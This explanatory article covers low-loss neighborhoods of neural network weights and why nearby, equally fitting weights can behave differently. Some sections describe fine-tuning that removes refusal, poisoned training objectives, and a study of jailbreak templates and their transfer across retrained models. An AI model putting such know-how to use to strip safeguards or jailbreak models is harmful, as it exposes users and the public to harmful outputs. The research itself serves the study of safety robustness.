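# Behaviors hidden in the low-loss neighborhood of trained weights

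## What counts as nearby weights that fit the data equally well?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A model with N weights corresponds to one point in an N-dimensional space, and present language models have billions of weights. Training picks out one point, but other points, some of them very close by, fit the training data about equally well. These neighbors may still behave differently on inputs that neither the training data nor the developer's tests cover. This matters for AI safety because the developer tests one point, and the model people end up using may be at a slightly different one after an update or a customer's own training.

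### Training, refusal and fine-tuning

Training lowers the loss, a score of how badly a model fits a given dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write it as an average over m examples:

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for the desired output and ℓ for the penalty on the model's error. The usual way to reduce the loss is gradient descent, which finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest from the current weights, takes a small step that way, and repeats. In a language model, the penalty on a piece of text is large when the model assigns that text a low probability.

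Language models go through several rounds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In later safety training, developers supply examples of acceptable answers, or reward such answers, until the model declines harmful requests. This is called refusal, and it is the safety behavior that experiments measure most often. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of rule-breaking requests, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor. For the newer Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also reports over-refusal, the declining of benign requests. Researchers who attack models usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers. Developers add further safeguards at deployment and in later monitoring, as the International AI Safety Report's *Second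 Key Update* (2025) describes, but refusal is the one included in the weights when someone downloads them.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. It starts from the parent's weights and usually stays fairly near them. A seed fixes the random elements of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so a new seed means a new starting point. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) therefore treat two models with different initial seeds as independent, even if both trained on the same data. Their statistical tests on the weights identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 2. One fine-tuned model was still recognizable after training on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments).

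### The low-loss region

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, supply the definition that the question needs. Fix a model design, a dataset D, a loss and a threshold c. The low-loss region is the set of all weight settings whose loss on D is at most c:

R(D, c) = {θ : L(θ, D) ≤ c}

The training method affects which point of the region R(D, c) a run reaches, but not where the region lies. The neighborhood of a trained model θ₀ is the set of weight settings within a stated distance r of it, and the low-loss neighborhood is the part of R(D, c) inside that distance. Anyone who makes a claim about nearby weights that fit equally well should therefore state the dataset, the threshold and the distance.

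A model with two weights shows how much the set of equally good weights depends on the dataset. Suppose f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. The squared-error loss is (w₁ − 1)², which does not depend on w₂ because x₂ is zero. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are 0.1 apart and both fit exactly, but on the input (1, 10) they output 1 and 2 respectively. Gradient descent leaves w₂ at its initial value, which depends on the random seed. A large network has many directions in weight space along which the training loss does not change.

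Adding training data can narrow the set of weights that fit. If the training set also contains the input (1, 10) with target 1, the only weights that fit exactly are (1, 0). Tian and colleagues state the general rule that each example constrains the weights, so the region for a larger dataset lies inside the region for any part of it. This rule is guaranteed only if every example must meet the loss threshold by itself. If the threshold applies to the average loss, low loss on many examples can offset high loss on a few. This matters for refusal. If one training example in a thousand concerns safety and the loss on those examples rises by 2, the average rises by 0.002, which a loose threshold would allow.

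Statisticians study a close relative of this region, the Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as the set of all models whose loss is within a tolerance of the best model's. Computing the whole set is generally infeasible for a neural network, so experimenters retrain with different random choices and keep the runs that score well enough. This yields only models that the chosen training procedure can reach. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) defines the set around a baseline model and calls it predictive multiplicity when some model in the set disagrees with the baseline on at least one input. The two-weight model meets that condition. But neither definition involves distance between weights, so models that disagree within a Rashomon set may not have nearby weights.

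In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) criticize earlier work for leaving "neighborhood" undefined. They define it as the set of points that can be reached in a straight line from the trained model without the cost ever crossing a threshold. For the cost, they mostly prefer KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ, to the loss. Two models with equal loss can make errors on different inputs, but a KL divergence near zero rules that out. KL divergence still compares models only on chosen inputs, so a comparison on (1, 0) alone would show no difference between the two linear models above.

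### Why distance is a poor guide to behavior

Similar weights guarantee similar outputs in a limited sense. For any fixed input, a network's output varies continuously with its weights. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, conclude that over a finite set of inputs, a bound on the difference between two models' outputs shrinks in proportion to the distance between the models. This bound may not hold for inputs outside the set. In the two-weight model, for example, shifting w₂ by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 times x₂, which is 0 on (1, 0), 1 on (1, 10), and 100 on (1, 1000). Thudi and colleagues also point out that similar outputs don't guarantee similar weights, because permuting a network's weights can leave every output identical while the distance is well above zero.

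Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey weight changes that leave a network's function the same. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the sums the next layer receives. A layer of h neurons has h! such orderings. Rescaling requires an activation function (the nonlinear step that each neuron applies) like ReLU, which passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering works for any activation, but continuous rescaling fails for common alternatives such as sigmoid and tanh. For example, f(x) = a·ReLU(bx) gives the same output for every input whether (a, b) is (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), yet these settings are about 9 apart, some ninety times the gap that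 doubled an output in the linear model.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have symmetries. Their attention heads work in parallel and can be reordered without affecting the result. Within a head, an engineer can multiply the "query" matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the "key" matrix. *QuaRot* (2024) relies on a theorem that a rotation can be applied throughout a transformer's weights without changing its output. Because of such symmetries, someone who fine-tunes a model and then shuffles its hidden units can defeat a distance measure that compares weights directly. Zhu and colleagues therefore match up the hidden units of the two models first.

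Symmetries that preserve the output on every input cannot hide any behavior. For example, a reordered network refuses exactly the same requests as the original. The changes that could hide a behavior are what Zhao and colleagues call data-dependent symmetries, which preserve the outputs on a particular batch of data but not necessarily on other inputs. Moving w₂ in the two-weight model is about the simplest example.

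Rescaling also distorts any measurement of how sensitive a model is to small changes in its weights. In the ReLU example, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but adding 0.1 to b raises the output by a tenth in the first and doubles it in the second. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) argues more generally that a change of parametrization can make the same minimum of the loss look much sharper or flatter.

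Li and colleagues met the problem in an experiment. They trained an image classifier once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, and the small-batch solution looked flatter. Then they switched on weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, and the large-batch solution looked flatter instead, though small batches gave the better test results both times. Their correction, filter normalization, draws a random direction d and rescales each filter in it (for an ordinary layer, the weights that feed one neuron) to the size of the matching filter in the model:

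dᵢⱼ ← (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖

The subscripts denote filter j of layer i. The size of a change is then measured relative to the weights it alters. This accounts for rescaling, but *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that rescaling is only one source of ambiguity in large networks. Ambiguity from neuron order is less of a problem when comparing a model with its fine-tuned descendants, because fine-tuning normally leaves the order unchanged.

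### Three meanings of an equal fit

"Fits equally well" can mean equal loss on all the training data, from pretraining through safety training, or on the latest fine-tuning data alone. It can also mean equal scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, usually graded as right or wrong.

A model's loss can rise substantially while some of its benchmark scores barely change. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small language model with 127 million weights on web text, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. Its loss on the web text rose from 2.94 to 3.49, so the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell by about 40%. Yet its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion, fell only from 40.2 to 39.8, and its score on the easier set of ARC science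 questions fell from 44.1 to 44.0. Some other scores also held steady, but the model had been close to guessing on those tests from the start, so the scores had little room to fall. Its score on one word-prediction benchmark did drop, from 32.4 to 26.8.

Grading is part of the explanation, because a right-or-wrong score changes only when an answer goes from right to wrong or the reverse, while the loss changes with every shift in probability. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, benchmark scores stayed flat over a range of noise levels in which likelihood-based scores changed smoothly. Within that range, the model often worded its answers differently but still got them right.

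A model can also stop refusing harmful requests while keeping its scores in mathematics and coding and a low loss on its latest fine-tuning data, if that data contained no refusals. Chen and colleagues report this pattern after ten steps of training on harmful requests. Such a model gives a low probability to the refusals in its safety data, so it has left the low-loss region of the full training data, provided that the loss threshold is tight enough to register a small share of examples. Outside researchers seldom have a company's full training data, so many experiments can check only the fine-tuning loss or the benchmarks. A finding that refusal vanished "at no cost" usually rests on one of those weaker tests.

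### Random change, further training and worst-case search

The weights can be moved in several ways. A random change adds noise, usually Gaussian, to every weight. Further training moves the weights to fit a new dataset. Worst-case search uses an optimizer to find the change of a given size that most damages a chosen behavior. Chen and colleagues study all three and call them the most-case, SFT-case (for supervised fine-tuning) and worst-case landscapes.

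In the two-weight model, for example, suppose the weights start at (1, 0) and can move a distance of 0.1. A worst-case search moves them along the direction (1, 10), which changes the output on the input (1, 10) by about 1. Further training on that input with a new target moves the weights along the same line, because the gradient points along it. A move of this length in a random direction changes the output by 0.64 on average.

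With two weights, a random change moves the model nearly as far along a given direction as a deliberate change of the same length would, but with billions of weights it moves the model far less. This is because a random change spreads its length over all N dimensions and puts only about 1/√N of it along any given one. Chen and colleagues added noise with a total length of about 251 to Qwen2.5-7B, which has roughly 7 billion weights, and at least 90% of its responses to harmful requests were still safe. That noise moves the weights only about 0.003 along any direction chosen in advance. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved them 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the step size, and fine-tuning on harmful requests moved them 0.071. These distances are much smaller than 251, but each lies entirely along one direction that training selected. A model that stays safe under the noise therefore won't necessarily stay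 safe after fine-tuning.

Whether nearby weights behave differently may therefore have different answers for the typical neighbor, the neighbor that a customer's training would reach, and the worst neighbor that exists. The worst-case search that Chen and colleagues ran found changes that wrecked general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety together, even at the smallest step they plotted. Weights like that no longer fit anything well, so the result is evidence of fragility but leaves open whether equally good neighbors differ. To test that, a search has to keep the training loss low while it attacks a single behavior, which in the two-weight model means changing only w₂. Shifting w₂ by 0.1 still changes the output on (1, 10) from 1 to 2 without raising the training loss.

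## Why can weights fit the training data and still fail on new inputs?

Training data constrain a network's weights only through the network's outputs on the training inputs. When there are more weights than training outputs, some changes to the weights leave all of those outputs unchanged but can alter the output on a new input. Calculus gives the size of this effect for small changes. For larger changes, researchers have run experiments that searched for and found weights that fit the training data but fail on other inputs.

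### Counting the free directions

Write f(θ, x) for the output of a network with weights θ on the input x, and take that output to be a single number. A small change Δ to the weights changes the output by about

f(θ + Δ, x) − f(θ, x) ≈ g(x) · Δ

Here g(x) is the gradient, a list of N numbers that give the rate at which the output changes with each weight. If k training outputs must keep their present values, each adds one linear equation, g(xᵢ) · Δ = 0, in the N unknown entries of Δ. These k equations leave at least N − k independent directions in which the weights can move, which we call the free directions. There are exactly N − k of them if no equation follows from the others, and more otherwise.

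An untested input x* has a gradient of its own, which splits into two perpendicular parts. One is a combination of the training gradients. The remainder, g_free, lies entirely within the free directions. A free move changes the output on x* only through this remainder, by g_free · Δ, and for a move of length r the change is largest when Δ points along g_free:

largest change = r ‖g_free‖

If g_free is zero, the training data determine the output on x*, at least for small moves in the weights. In the two-weight model of the previous section, g_free on the input (1, 10) is (0, 10), so moving the second weight by 0.1 changes the output by 1.

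A random free move does much less. With M free directions, a move of length r spreads over all of them, and its typical (root-mean-square) effect is

typical change = r ‖g_free‖ / √M

When the number of free directions, M, is a billion, √M is about 31,600, so a typical random move has about 1/31,600 of the effect of the worst move of the same length. Testing more random moves hardly helps, because the largest effect among a thousand of them is usually three or four times the typical one, which is still thousands of times smaller than the effect of the worst move.

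The argument is only first-order. A network's output is nonlinear in its weights, so moving along a free direction changes the training outputs by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the k training gradients are independent, the implicit function theorem guarantees that a smooth surface of N − k dimensions passes through θ, on which the training outputs stay exactly constant. There is no such guarantee if the gradients are dependent. For example, the function w₁² + w₂² has zero gradient at (0, 0), so both directions are free to first order, but any move away from that point changes the output.

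### Allowing a small rise in loss

Nobody needs the training outputs to stay exactly constant, only the loss to stay low. At a minimum, a point where no small change lowers the loss, a change Δ raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature of the loss in every direction. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the permitted changes fill an ellipsoid that is long where the curvature is low. Provided that H is invertible, so that no direction is perfectly flat, the output on an untested input with gradient g can change by at most

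√(2ε gᵀH⁻¹g)

To see why, let u = H^½Δ. This turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius √(2ε), and the output change g · Δ becomes (H^−½g) · u, which is largest when u points along H^−½g. Along the principal directions of H, with curvatures hⱼ and gradient components gⱼ, gᵀH⁻¹g is the sum of gⱼ²/hⱼ. The largest terms come from directions in which changing the weights strongly affects the untested output but barely affects the training loss. The bound is proportional to √ε, so a tolerance a hundred times tighter cuts the possible output change only tenfold.

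Suppose the two-weight model gets a second training example, the input (0, 0.1) with target 0. The model now has two independent constraints on its two weights, so no direction is free. But the curvature along w₂ is only 0.01, so by the formula, the output on (1, 10) can still change by 1 while the average loss rises by 0.00005.

Averaging over a large dataset has a similar effect. If only one of m examples constrains some output, and the loss is squared error, that output can move by √(mε) while the average loss rises by ε. With a million examples and a rise of 0.0001, the output can move by 10.

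### When there are more constraints than weights

For pretraining, the count N − k usually isn't useful. A model with 7 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens has more than 140 constraints per weight, even if we count only the probability of each correct token. N − k is then negative, so any freedom to change the weights has to come from redundancy among the constraints or tolerance in the loss. The loss has some tolerance because text is unpredictable and the loss levels off well above zero. A change to the weights can therefore make predictions slightly better on some passages and slightly worse on others without raising the average loss.

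Fine-tuning provides far fewer constraints. Counted the same way, a thousand answers of 200 tokens each give 200,000 constraints, or one for every 35,000 weights. The fine-tuning loss therefore leaves almost every direction in weight space unconstrained.

Redundancy often arises because a network discards information. If an early layer produces the same activations (the numbers it passes on) for two training inputs, the two inputs have the same gradient with respect to every later weight. If their targets also match, they act as a single constraint on those weights. More extremely, a ReLU neuron may output zero on all the training data. Its outgoing weights then multiply zero, and small changes to its incoming weights normally leave its output at zero, so all these weights can change slightly without affecting the training loss. But a new input that activates the neuron would make the network's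 output depend on them.

Scherlis and Belrose found a simple example in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Several pixels were blank in every validation image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the measured behavior. Two networks that differ only in those weights could still respond differently to a new image with ink at one of those pixels.

Not every flat direction allows hidden behavior. Rescaling symmetries, for example, create flat directions but add nothing to g_free, so counting flat directions overestimates how much hidden behavior is possible.

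### Two local volumes

Scherlis and Belrose measure two volumes around a trained model's weights. The local loss volume is the size of the surrounding region in which the loss on a dataset stays low. The local KL volume is the size of the region in which the model's output probabilities stay close to their original values. Nearby weights that fit the data but give different answers can count toward the loss volume but not the KL volume.

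They express a region's size as the probability that weights drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize the network would land in it. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they put the chance of landing within a KL divergence of 0.01 at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. They compared outputs on just 20 text sequences, or 10,926 tokens.

The volume estimate comes from picking random directions, measuring how far the weights can move in each before the outputs change too much, and combining those distances. A random direction is a mixture of all the steep and flat ones, and the steep ones limit how far the weights can move. For example, an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 along the other half has the same volume as a sphere of radius 10, but in high dimensions almost every random direction from its center reaches the surface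 after about 1.4 units. Scherlis and Belrose found that simple random sampling would, with high probability, underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduced the error by sampling flatter directions more often. The distance at which random noise breaks a model is therefore a poor estimate of how far the weights can move in a well-chosen direction.

Their measurements also bear on the tolerance formula's assumption that the loss rises quadratically. If it does, the volume should grow as the cutoff to the power N/2, and in Pythia the KL volume roughly did. Earlier work that used the training loss found smaller exponents, which suggests that some directions are flatter than a quadratic bowl with an invertible Hessian allows. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from their use of KL divergence, or from the initialization distribution, which limits how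 much the flat directions can contribute to the volume.

### Finding bad solutions on purpose

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, searched for weights that classify the training images correctly and new images wrongly. They changed the training objective to

(1 − β) × (loss on the training set) + β × (reversed loss on a poison set)

The poison set contains more images from the same source, and the reversed loss is low when the network gets them wrong. The factor β sets how much each part of the loss counts. A network with enough weights can bring both parts close to zero.

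In one experiment, researchers tested poisoned training on photographs of house numbers, using the dataset's 531,000 extra images as the poison set. The ordinary and poisoned networks had the same design and initial weights, and both reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On the test images, accuracy was 97.1% with ordinary training and 28.2% with poisoned training, even though the test images were not in the poison set.

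Huang and colleagues then looked at where such solutions lie, using a toy task with two interleaved spirals of points. Ordinary training ended at 98.5% test accuracy. They switched to the poisoned objective from points all along the training path, and each time reached a nearby solution with near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They judged the solutions to be nearby from a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which can distort distances and so doesn't reliably show how near they are.

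Training can also reach a bad solution when the objective doesn't reward errors on new inputs. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained image classifiers on random labels, then continued on the correct labels with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one standard network fitted the correct training labels perfectly but reached only 56.0% accuracy on the test set. The same network reached 84.8% when it started from ordinary random weights.

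The bad start did its damage only when training was plain. With randomly cropped and flipped images, a penalty on large weights, and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), the network reached 95.3% from either start. Any one of these aids alone repaired most of the harm:

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
|---|---|---|
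| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues also measured how far training moved the weights, as a fraction of the size of the final weights. Plain training moved them 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the bad start. SGD stopped at the closest weights that fit the labels, and so kept most of what the network had learned from the random labels. This is relevant to fine-tuning, which also starts from weights trained on another dataset.

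Neither experiment shows a disastrous solution very close to a good one. Liu and colleagues measured the distance from the start of a training run to its end, not from the good network to the bad one. The calculus covers small changes to the weights and these searches cover larger ones, so it is still unclear how close to a good model the large failures begin.

### Are bad solutions too sharp to matter?

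The usual reply, which Huang and colleagues also give, is that bad solutions exist but ordinary training almost never finds them. Their poisoned solutions were sharp, meaning that small weight changes raised the training loss quickly. They attribute this to the network's boundary between classes. In a poisoned network, the boundary winds closely around individual training points instead of leaving a wide margin as a good network does, so a slight shift puts some points on the wrong side.

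In high dimensions, a small difference in a region's width makes an enormous difference in its volume. If a network has 270,000 weights, a low-loss region 9% wider in every direction has about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. For the house numbers, Huang and colleagues estimated that good solutions occupy more volume than bad ones by at least that factor. A search that picked low-loss weights at random would practically never land on a bad solution. They also trained one network with 13 methods, two of which used no gradients, and it generalized well every time, so SGD alone can't explain why training finds good solutions.

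*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) points out that this argument doesn't explain why solutions differ so much in volume. The paper argues that they differ because far more weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones.

A more basic objection is that measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region doesn't separate good minima from bad ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* proves that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, essentially every minimum belongs to a connected low-loss region of infinite volume. The proof takes a small box of low-loss weights around the minimum, multiplies the first layer by a number α and divides the second by α. This gives a new box where the loss is just as low. If the two layers have equally many weights, the new box has the same volume as the old one,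 and the two don't overlap if α is large enough. Repeating the step gives infinitely many separate boxes, so their total volume is infinite. If the layers differ in size, rescaling can make the volume of a single box as large as desired.

Later measurements avoid the worst of this problem. Huang and colleagues used filter normalization. Scherlis and Belrose weighted the volume by the initialization distribution, which keeps it finite, and also found a smaller volume around a poisoned network, in their case an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They could see the difference even on clean images that weren't used in the poisoning. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for roughly the first 30,000 steps, and the smaller one only late in training.

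Sharpness distinguishes poisoned solutions from ordinary ones, but it isn't a reliable sign of a bad solution in general. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) showed this without any poisoning. The study trained one network on all 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and another of the same design on just 60 of them. The first reached 97.7% test accuracy and the second 67.5%, though both fit the 60 images. Measured on those 60 images alone, the loss was sharper around the better network's weights, and smaller random changes to them pushed it over a set limit. Training on 60 images never finds this better solution, which occupies far less volume in the space of possible weights.

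Fan and colleagues found that nearly all low-loss regions shrink as the dataset grows. Broad regions that generalize poorly shrink fastest or vanish, leaving a solution that was comparatively sharp when there was less data. Mislabeled data shrank the regions more than the same amount of correctly labeled data, which suggests that most sharp solutions are bad and a few are very good. The pattern held for several image datasets but broke down in the spiral task and in modular arithmetic once the datasets were large enough. They did not test language models.

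The volume that a type of solution occupies in weight space helps predict whether undirected training will find it. On a small dataset, training may well find a solution that generalizes poorly. Even when bad weights occupy little volume, someone can still find them by searching for them deliberately, and Liu and colleagues reached them with plain SGD by choosing a bad starting point.

### Partly overlapping regions in modular addition

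Training data can leave the right answer to new inputs undetermined even when the task is simple and free of noise, as in experiments by Tian and colleagues. They trained a two-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. They used a random half of the 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers for training and the other half for validation, which means checking the model on examples it hasn't trained on.

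The network fit the training half after about 1,000 passes through the data, while its validation accuracy stayed low. Much later, validation accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed generalization called grokking. Tian and colleagues' explanation is that each half of the data has its own region of low-loss weights, and the two regions only partly overlap. The weights first enter a part of the training half's region where the validation loss is high. The training loss isn't zero there, so the weights keep moving. As validation accuracy climbed, the training loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002, which fits their explanation that the weights were crossing into the overlap.

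Fan and colleagues' runs on arithmetic modulo 97 were consistent with this. Between 500 and 5,000 passes, test accuracy rose sharply while the training loss barely changed. The volume around the weights shrank steadily over the same period, so the solution that generalized was the narrower one.

Tian and colleagues then changed how they split the data, keeping the training set size, network and training settings the same. Addition gives the same result in either order, so they always put (a, b) and (b, a) in the same half. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, validation accuracy stayed low to the end. The same network had learned both halves under the random split, so weights that solve the whole task existed, but training on this half did not lead to them.

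What changed was how much of the task the training half covers. Under a random split, each unordered pair has two chances to appear in training, so about 75% of the pairs appear in at least one order. When both orders stay together, the figure is 50%. Tian and colleagues varied this coverage in two ways, by shrinking a random training set and by keeping only some of the mirrored pairs together:

| How the data were split | Coverage of unordered pairs | Delayed generalization? |
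|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% for training | 0.747 | Yes |
| Random, 45% for training | 0.695 | Yes |
| Half for training, 60% of mirrored pairs kept together | 0.680 | Yes |
| Half for training, 70% of mirrored pairs kept together | 0.648 | No |
| Random, 40% for training | 0.637 | No |
| Half for training, all mirrored pairs kept together | 0.500 | No |

In both series, the change happens when coverage is between about 0.64 and 0.70, which the number of training examples alone would not predict. Examples that repeat what others imply do little to rule out wrong solutions. These examples resemble the redundant constraints in the free-direction count, although Tian and colleagues did not compare the gradients of mirrored pairs.

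Their stronger claim, that poor overlap between the regions is the root cause of grokking, rests on indirect evidence because nobody can compute the volume of such regions exactly. As one check, they searched for weights that fit one half of the data but fail on the other. Each step combined the direction that lowers the training loss, weighted 0.6, with the direction that raises the validation loss, weighted 0.4. They used a harder task, xʸ modulo 1997. With x and y below 97, the search easily found weights with nearly perfect accuracy on one half and almost none on the other. With more data, such weights became harder to find, and on the full set the search could no longer fit even the training half. This may mean the bad solutions had disappeared, or only that the task had become too hard for the network.

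Tian and colleagues also tested the effect of network size on addition modulo 97. They halved and then doubled the number of layers, the attention heads per layer and the width, and trained each version under many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Runs in which training and validation accuracy rose together were more common in the small network and rare in the large one. This may be because extra weights add free directions, which the same training half does not constrain.

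## Do models trained the same way behave the same on untested inputs?

Researchers test how much chance affects training by repeating a run with a new random seed and comparing the two models on inputs that the training data don't cover. The models often behave differently on those inputs, even when their ordinary test scores are nearly the same. However, in the largest recent study, the models whose behavior differs most are far apart in weight space, so their differences are poor evidence about any one model's neighborhood.

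### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. The faults of these models vary from one retrained copy to the next. This differs from the more familiar problem of training data that contain a misleading clue. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may learn to look for the ink with which doctors mark suspicious spots, because the ink predicts cancer in the training images. We would expect every retrained copy to have that fault.

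To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random seed. They compared how much the copies varied on held-out data and on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behavior. The systems they used are now dated, but the method is still in use.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its accuracy on the altered ones.

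D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained five copies of BERT Large, an early transformer language model with 340 million weights. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models produced ratings that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how much more similar each model rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, to the same sentence about a woman than to the same sentence about a man. The correlation between this difference and the share of women in each profession in the United States was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, so some relied on gender stereotypes far more than others. More accurate models were only slightly more likely to rely on them.

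Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, measure underspecification with a quantity similar to the volumes in the previous section. They take the largest set of models that all have low training and validation loss but almost always disagree on data from a different distribution. The degree of underspecification is the fraction of the space of possible models that this set fills. Held-out scores can't identify the best model in the set, so a developer has to add assumptions or test the behavior directly.

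### A hundred fine-tuning runs of BERT

The best-known example of underspecification in language models uses a test called HANS. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to check whether models use sentence structure. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model gets this wrong if it only checks that every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

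That shortcut works well on MNLI, a standard training set for the task. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the model can easily get the right answer from a negation in the first sentence instead. Models that use the shortcut can therefore do almost as well on the training data as models that understand the sentences. When the researchers added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the models relied less on such shortcuts.

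McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, such as "the doctor" and "the lawyer", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

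How much the runs differed depended heavily on the type of sentence. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", no model got more than 4% right. Because the runs agreed with one another, retraining with new seeds would not have revealed this fault, but a direct test did.

D'Amour and colleagues later repeated the experiment with their five pretrained copies of BERT. Scores on HANS varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, and scores on the standard test barely predicted which models would do well on HANS.

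### Which jailbreaks work on which copy?

The largest study of this question in safety-trained language models is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which Chang, Kuo and colleagues published in October 2026. They investigated whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, produces a model that is vulnerable to the same jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusal).

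The researchers started from a public collection of pretrained models with about a billion weights each. The collection covers 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text, with three pretraining seeds for each recipe. They post-trained each of these 75 base models twice on the same examples, some of which showed refusals. The two runs used different seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

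For every prompt, a second AI model judged how many of the 20 answers were not refusals. Chang and colleagues then correlated these rates across prompts for each pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. Since 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models would fall short of 1. To correct for this, the researchers used the formula

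corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

where r is the raw correlation and ρ₁ and ρ₂ show how well each model's rates agree with a repeat measurement of the same model. With typical values from the study, a raw correlation of 0.930 and agreements of about 0.945 give a corrected correlation of 0.984.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that nearly always work on one model and also on the other | Leads of 10–20 points between two attack templates that reverse |
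|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data recipe, different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Starting a new pretraining run changed the pattern of weak spots about five times as much as then changing the data recipe as well. The three correlations had the same order in all 25 recipes. The gap between models from one run and models from different runs also appeared in smaller models with 150 million and 300 million weights.

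The study included 91 attack templates, fixed texts that an attacker can wrap around any harmful request. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, and in 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Someone who tests only one model may therefore misidentify the most dangerous template for its sister models. Attacks still often carry over, however. The 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data.

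The correlation of 0.811 also overstates how similar the runs are in detail. Almost any model refuses the plainest harmful requests and complies with the strongest templates, which raises every correlation. Chang and colleagues therefore took 1,212 prompts that combine a known template with a known request, and subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. The gap between the correlation for models from the same run and the correlation for models from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

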